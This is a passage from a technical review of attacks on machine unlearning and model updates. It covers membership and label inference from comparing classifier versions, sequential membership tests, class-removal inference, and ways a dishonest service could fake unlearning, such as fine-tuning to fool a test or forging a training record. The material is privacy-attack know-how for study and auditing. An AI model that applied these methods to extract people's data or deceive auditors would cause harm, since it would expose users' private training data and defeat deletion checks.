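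The method is better suited to testing whether one suspected example was deleted than to searching a whole training set for it, because even a high score may still leave many examples ranked above the deleted one. At 0.983, about 85 of the 5,000 training examples would rank above it on average, and at 0.511 about 2,400 would. These figures assume that the attack scores examples still in the training data much as it scores examples that were never there. This was mostly true of the check-in data, where the attack could barely tell the two groups apart.

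Other changes made at the same time only partly hide a deletion. For logistic regression on the check-in data, deleting ten examples together lowered the score from 0.972 to 0.842. When the service deleted ten examples and added ten new ones, the score was 0.940. Chen and colleagues call this a slight drop from 0.972, but the 0.972 came from their earlier test of a single deletion, so the effect of the additions is unclear. The additions evidently didn't protect the deleted examples.

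Returning only the highest probability lowered the score for the same kind of model from about 0.97 to 0.95. Returning only the label lowered it to close to 0.5, because deleting one example rarely changes the label. Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker might recover the probabilities by sending many altered copies of a picture, but they didn't test this or the effect of rounding. In the one-weight model, removing an example changes its probability by about 0.000002, so rounding to three decimal places would hide the change.

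Differential privacy with ε = 4.64 also worked against the attack, lowering the score to about 0.52, even though the formal guarantee is very weak at that level. SISA weakened the attack too, because each example influences only one of several networks.

### Reading the label of a new picture

An attacker without a candidate example to test can still learn something about a new one. Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (*Updates-Leak*, 2019) updated trained classifiers on one example and tried to infer its label. Their attacker sends the same 100 pictures to the model before and after the update and subtracts one set of output probabilities from the other. With ten classes, this gives 1,000 numbers, from which a small network predicts the label. The attacker trains that network on 10,000 different updates of an imitation of the classifier.

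The attack found the right label 96% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 68% of the time on MNIST, compared with about 10% for guessing on either dataset. On check-in data, it found the right label 97% of the time, compared with 29% for guessing.

This is possible because features from ReLU units are never negative. An online step in the last layer therefore raises the score of the labelled class on every picture that shares a feature with the new one, and lowers the scores of the other classes. After a step on the tabby labelled "truck", truck scores would rise on the 100 pictures. The attacker would learn which label the service used, but not that it was wrong. If the network is already confident of the label, these changes are tiny, which may explain the weaker result on the easy MNIST digits.

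Salem and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the new example. They report that, measured by squared error, their reconstructions were 22% better on MNIST and 107% better on CIFAR-10 than a random example with the correct label. An error can't fall by more than 100%, so the second figure presumably means that the random example's error was about twice as large. This is a low standard, because the squared error between two random pictures from a class is, on average, exactly twice that between a picture and the class average. Someone who knew only that the new example was a truck could score a gain of 100% by submitting the average of all truck pictures. Chen and colleagues observe that the reconstructions don't look much like the originals.

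Larger updates protect individual examples better. When the service added 100 CIFAR-10 pictures at once, the attack identified the most common label among them only 29% of the time.

### Using a series of versions

A service that updates its model every day leaves a long trail of versions. Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026), in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, worked out which of them matter. They start with the simplest possible model, a running average of all the data so far. A batch of n examples arrives each day, and the batch on day τ may contain the candidate. Anyone who has the running averages μ̂ from two consecutive days can calculate the average of that day's batch:

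$$\bar{X}_\tau = \tau\, \hat\mu_\tau - (\tau - 1)\, \hat\mu_{\tau-1}$$

The other versions add no information about the candidate, which Michel and colleagues call the isolation property. If the candidate lies m standard deviations from the mean of the data, including it in a batch of n examples moves the batch average by m/√n standard deviations of that average. If the attacker sees only the final average after T days, the shift is smaller by a factor of √T.

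With 1,000 independent features, a typical example is about 32 standard deviations from the mean in total. In a batch of 100, it shifts the batch average by about 3.2 of the average's own standard deviations. If the features follow bell curves and the attacker knows their means and spreads, he can rank an included example above an absent one about 99% of the time. If he sees only the final average after 100 days, the shift is 0.32 and he ranks them correctly about 59% of the time. The same reasoning explains why Chen and colleagues' attack weakened when several deletions separated the two model versions it compared.

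For a network, the parameter update replaces the batch average. The test compares the direction of the update with the candidate's gradient, giving more weight to directions in which ordinary gradients vary little. An example with an unusual gradient is easier to identify because few other examples in the batch could have moved the parameters the same way.

This test requires the parameters, knowledge of the training procedure and similar data for comparison. A simpler version needs only the loss on the candidate before and after the update. Both work best if the attacker knows when the example would have arrived, because otherwise they must test every update, which risks more false alarms. Michel and colleagues intend the tests mainly for owners, who can insert an example and measure how often the test detects it. If the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time and misses the example 20%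 of the time, the training can't satisfy differential privacy with a negligible δ and an ε below ln(0.80/0.05), or about 2.8. In their audit of a classifier trained on clothing images, only the test that used the parameters still gave a positive lower limit on ε as the number of versions grew.

### Working without the old version

An attacker who arrives after the update may have only the new model. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that use it to infer which classes the service has removed. For each class, one attack starts with random pixels and adjusts them to make the model as confident as possible of that class. If the service has removed every truck image, the highest probability the attacker can reach for "truck" is unusually low.

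When the service had removed one of ten classes, attackers with access to the parameters correctly judged about 98% of classes as removed or kept. Attackers who could only send queries judged about 77% correctly, which is weak because always answering "kept" would be right 90% of the time. We can't infer much from either result about removing a single example, because deleting one cat example leaves 999 others in the class.

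### Checking that a service has unlearned a picture

A user could check whether the service honoured a deletion request by running a membership test on both versions of the model. But the service knows from the request which picture the user will test. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Really Unlearned?* that a dishonest service can fine-tune its model until the output for that picture resembles the output for one it never trained on. The user then wrongly concludes from the test that the service deleted the picture, while the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

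Xu and colleagues' own method checks a different picture from the one in the deletion request. The user first plants a set of trigger examples in the training data, which make the model misclassify one chosen picture, the reaction example. The user then asks for the triggers to be deleted and checks whether the model now classifies the reaction example correctly. Xu and colleagues make the triggers by gradient matching, as Di and colleagues did for their camouflage pictures, changing the pixels slightly and leaving the labels unaltered. In their main tests, the model always misclassified the reaction example before the deletion and always classified it correctly afterwards, but the triggers made up 5% of the training data.

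Until the deletion, the service runs a model with a planted error, much as it would after a poisoning attack. The method can verify only the removal of planted examples, so it can't help the user who uploaded an ordinary tabby. Xu and colleagues argue that the service can't work out the reaction example from the triggers, partly because different reaction examples produce different triggers. In principle, that would make the reaction example easier to identify, because each set of triggers would match only one.

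They also tested whether a single example could change a prediction without being planted. They trained a simple model on MNIST, chose five misclassified test images and used the influence formula to find the training image most harmful to each. After they removed that image and retrained, the loss on the test image fell sharply in every case and the model classified it correctly. Removing a random training image did not lower any of the losses. Even if retraining alone had a 50% chance of correcting each test image, the chance of correcting all five would be only 1 in 32.

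The experiment should still be repeated, because the formula in the paper has the wrong sign. As written, it would select the image whose removal should raise the loss most. The improvement suggests that the sign is only a misprint. But in the paper's example of a 5 that the model took for a 6, the supposedly harmful images were all labelled 5 and the helpful ones 6, as one might expect if the experiment had also used the wrong sign. When Xu and colleagues tried the same procedure on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, removing the selected images did not lower the losses.

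*Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (Xu, Zhu and Zhou, 2024) proposes another approach, which needs no planted examples. A trusted third party tries to recover training pictures from the parameters before and after unlearning, then checks whether the deleted one has disappeared. The recovery relies on the parameters being a weighted sum with one term per training example, the same property that Melamed and colleagues used for gradient ascent. Recovering the deleted picture after unlearning would be strong evidence that the service had not unlearned it, but failing to recover it is much weaker evidence that the service had, because some examples have a weight of zero in the sum and may be unrecoverable even from the original model.

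Checks based on different evidence can also disagree. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, cites a case in which a model passed one test and failed another. The survey warns that a service could publish only the favourable result.

### The same parameters from other data

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody can prove from a model's parameters alone that a service unlearned an example, because different training data could have produced the same parameters. A gradient step depends only on the average gradient of its batch. For example, in a model with one weight, a batch with gradients of −0.05 and 0.03 produces the same step as one with −0.04 and 0.02.

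A dishonest service can use this to forge a training record. For each step whose batch contained the tabby, it draws random batches from the other pictures and substitutes the one that gives the most similar step. The record now describes training without the tabby, yet leads to the existing model. An auditor who allows for rounding differences when repeating the steps may accept the forgery. Thudi and colleagues call two datasets forgeable if such substitutions stay within a set error at every step, and they report achieving this with standard networks and datasets. If unlearning only means having parameters that training without the tabby could produce, the service has unlearned the tabby without changing the model.

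The forgery is unlikely to match exactly unless the service has duplicate pictures or invents pictures for the purpose. There are about 10²⁴² ways to choose 100 of the service's other 9,999 pictures, but a step changes 7,000 parameters, and the signs of those changes alone have more than 10²¹⁰⁰ possible patterns. An approximate match is easy for a typical tabby, whose gradient is nearly zero and has a weight of only one hundredth in the average. It is harder for a mislabelled or unusual picture, since few others have a similar gradient.

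Membership tests are still useful despite this argument. Other data could have produced the same parameters, but that may be very improbable, and the tests measure how much better one explanation fits than the other. They can give good evidence that an honest service made a mistake. A dishonest service can manipulate both the model and the record, so the tests can't force it to prove its claim.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can check only that the service correctly ran a particular unlearning algorithm. They suggest verifiable computation, which lets one party prove that it ran a calculation as stated. A chained training record could serve a similar purpose if the auditor, not the service, supplied the random seed for retraining. The seed would fix the batches in advance, so the service could no longer search for convenient substitute batches.

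### What the methods need, and the case of relabelling

| Method | Versions needed | Access needed | Examples needed | Shown for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Before and after | Probabilities; the highest is enough | A candidate | Deletion, also with simultaneous additions |
| Salem and colleagues | Before and after | Probabilities for 100 pictures | No candidate | Addition |
| Michel and colleagues | Just before and just after | Parameters, or the loss on the candidate | A candidate | Addition |
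| Zheng and colleagues | After only | Parameters or probabilities | No candidate | Deletion of whole classes |
| Xu and colleagues, influential pairs | Before and after | One predicted label | Usually planted triggers | Deletion, mostly of large groups |
| Xu and colleagues, recovered pictures | Before and after | Parameters | The deleted picture, for comparison | Deletion |

None of these results involves relabelling an example that stays in the training data. Relabelling should often be easier to detect than deletion, because it moves the parameters much further when the model gives the correct label a high probability. Relabelling a picture from cat to truck should also lower the model's probability of cat for that picture and raise its probability of truck. Chen and colleagues' attack could probably be adapted by training the attack model on imitations in which one label has changed.

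The search would be larger, however, because with ten classes, each of the service's 10,000 pictures has nine possible wrong labels. That makes 90,000 combinations to test, which makes a false match from retraining noise more likely. An owner who kept the earlier training data doesn't need any of these methods, because they can find the changed label by comparing the old and new lists.
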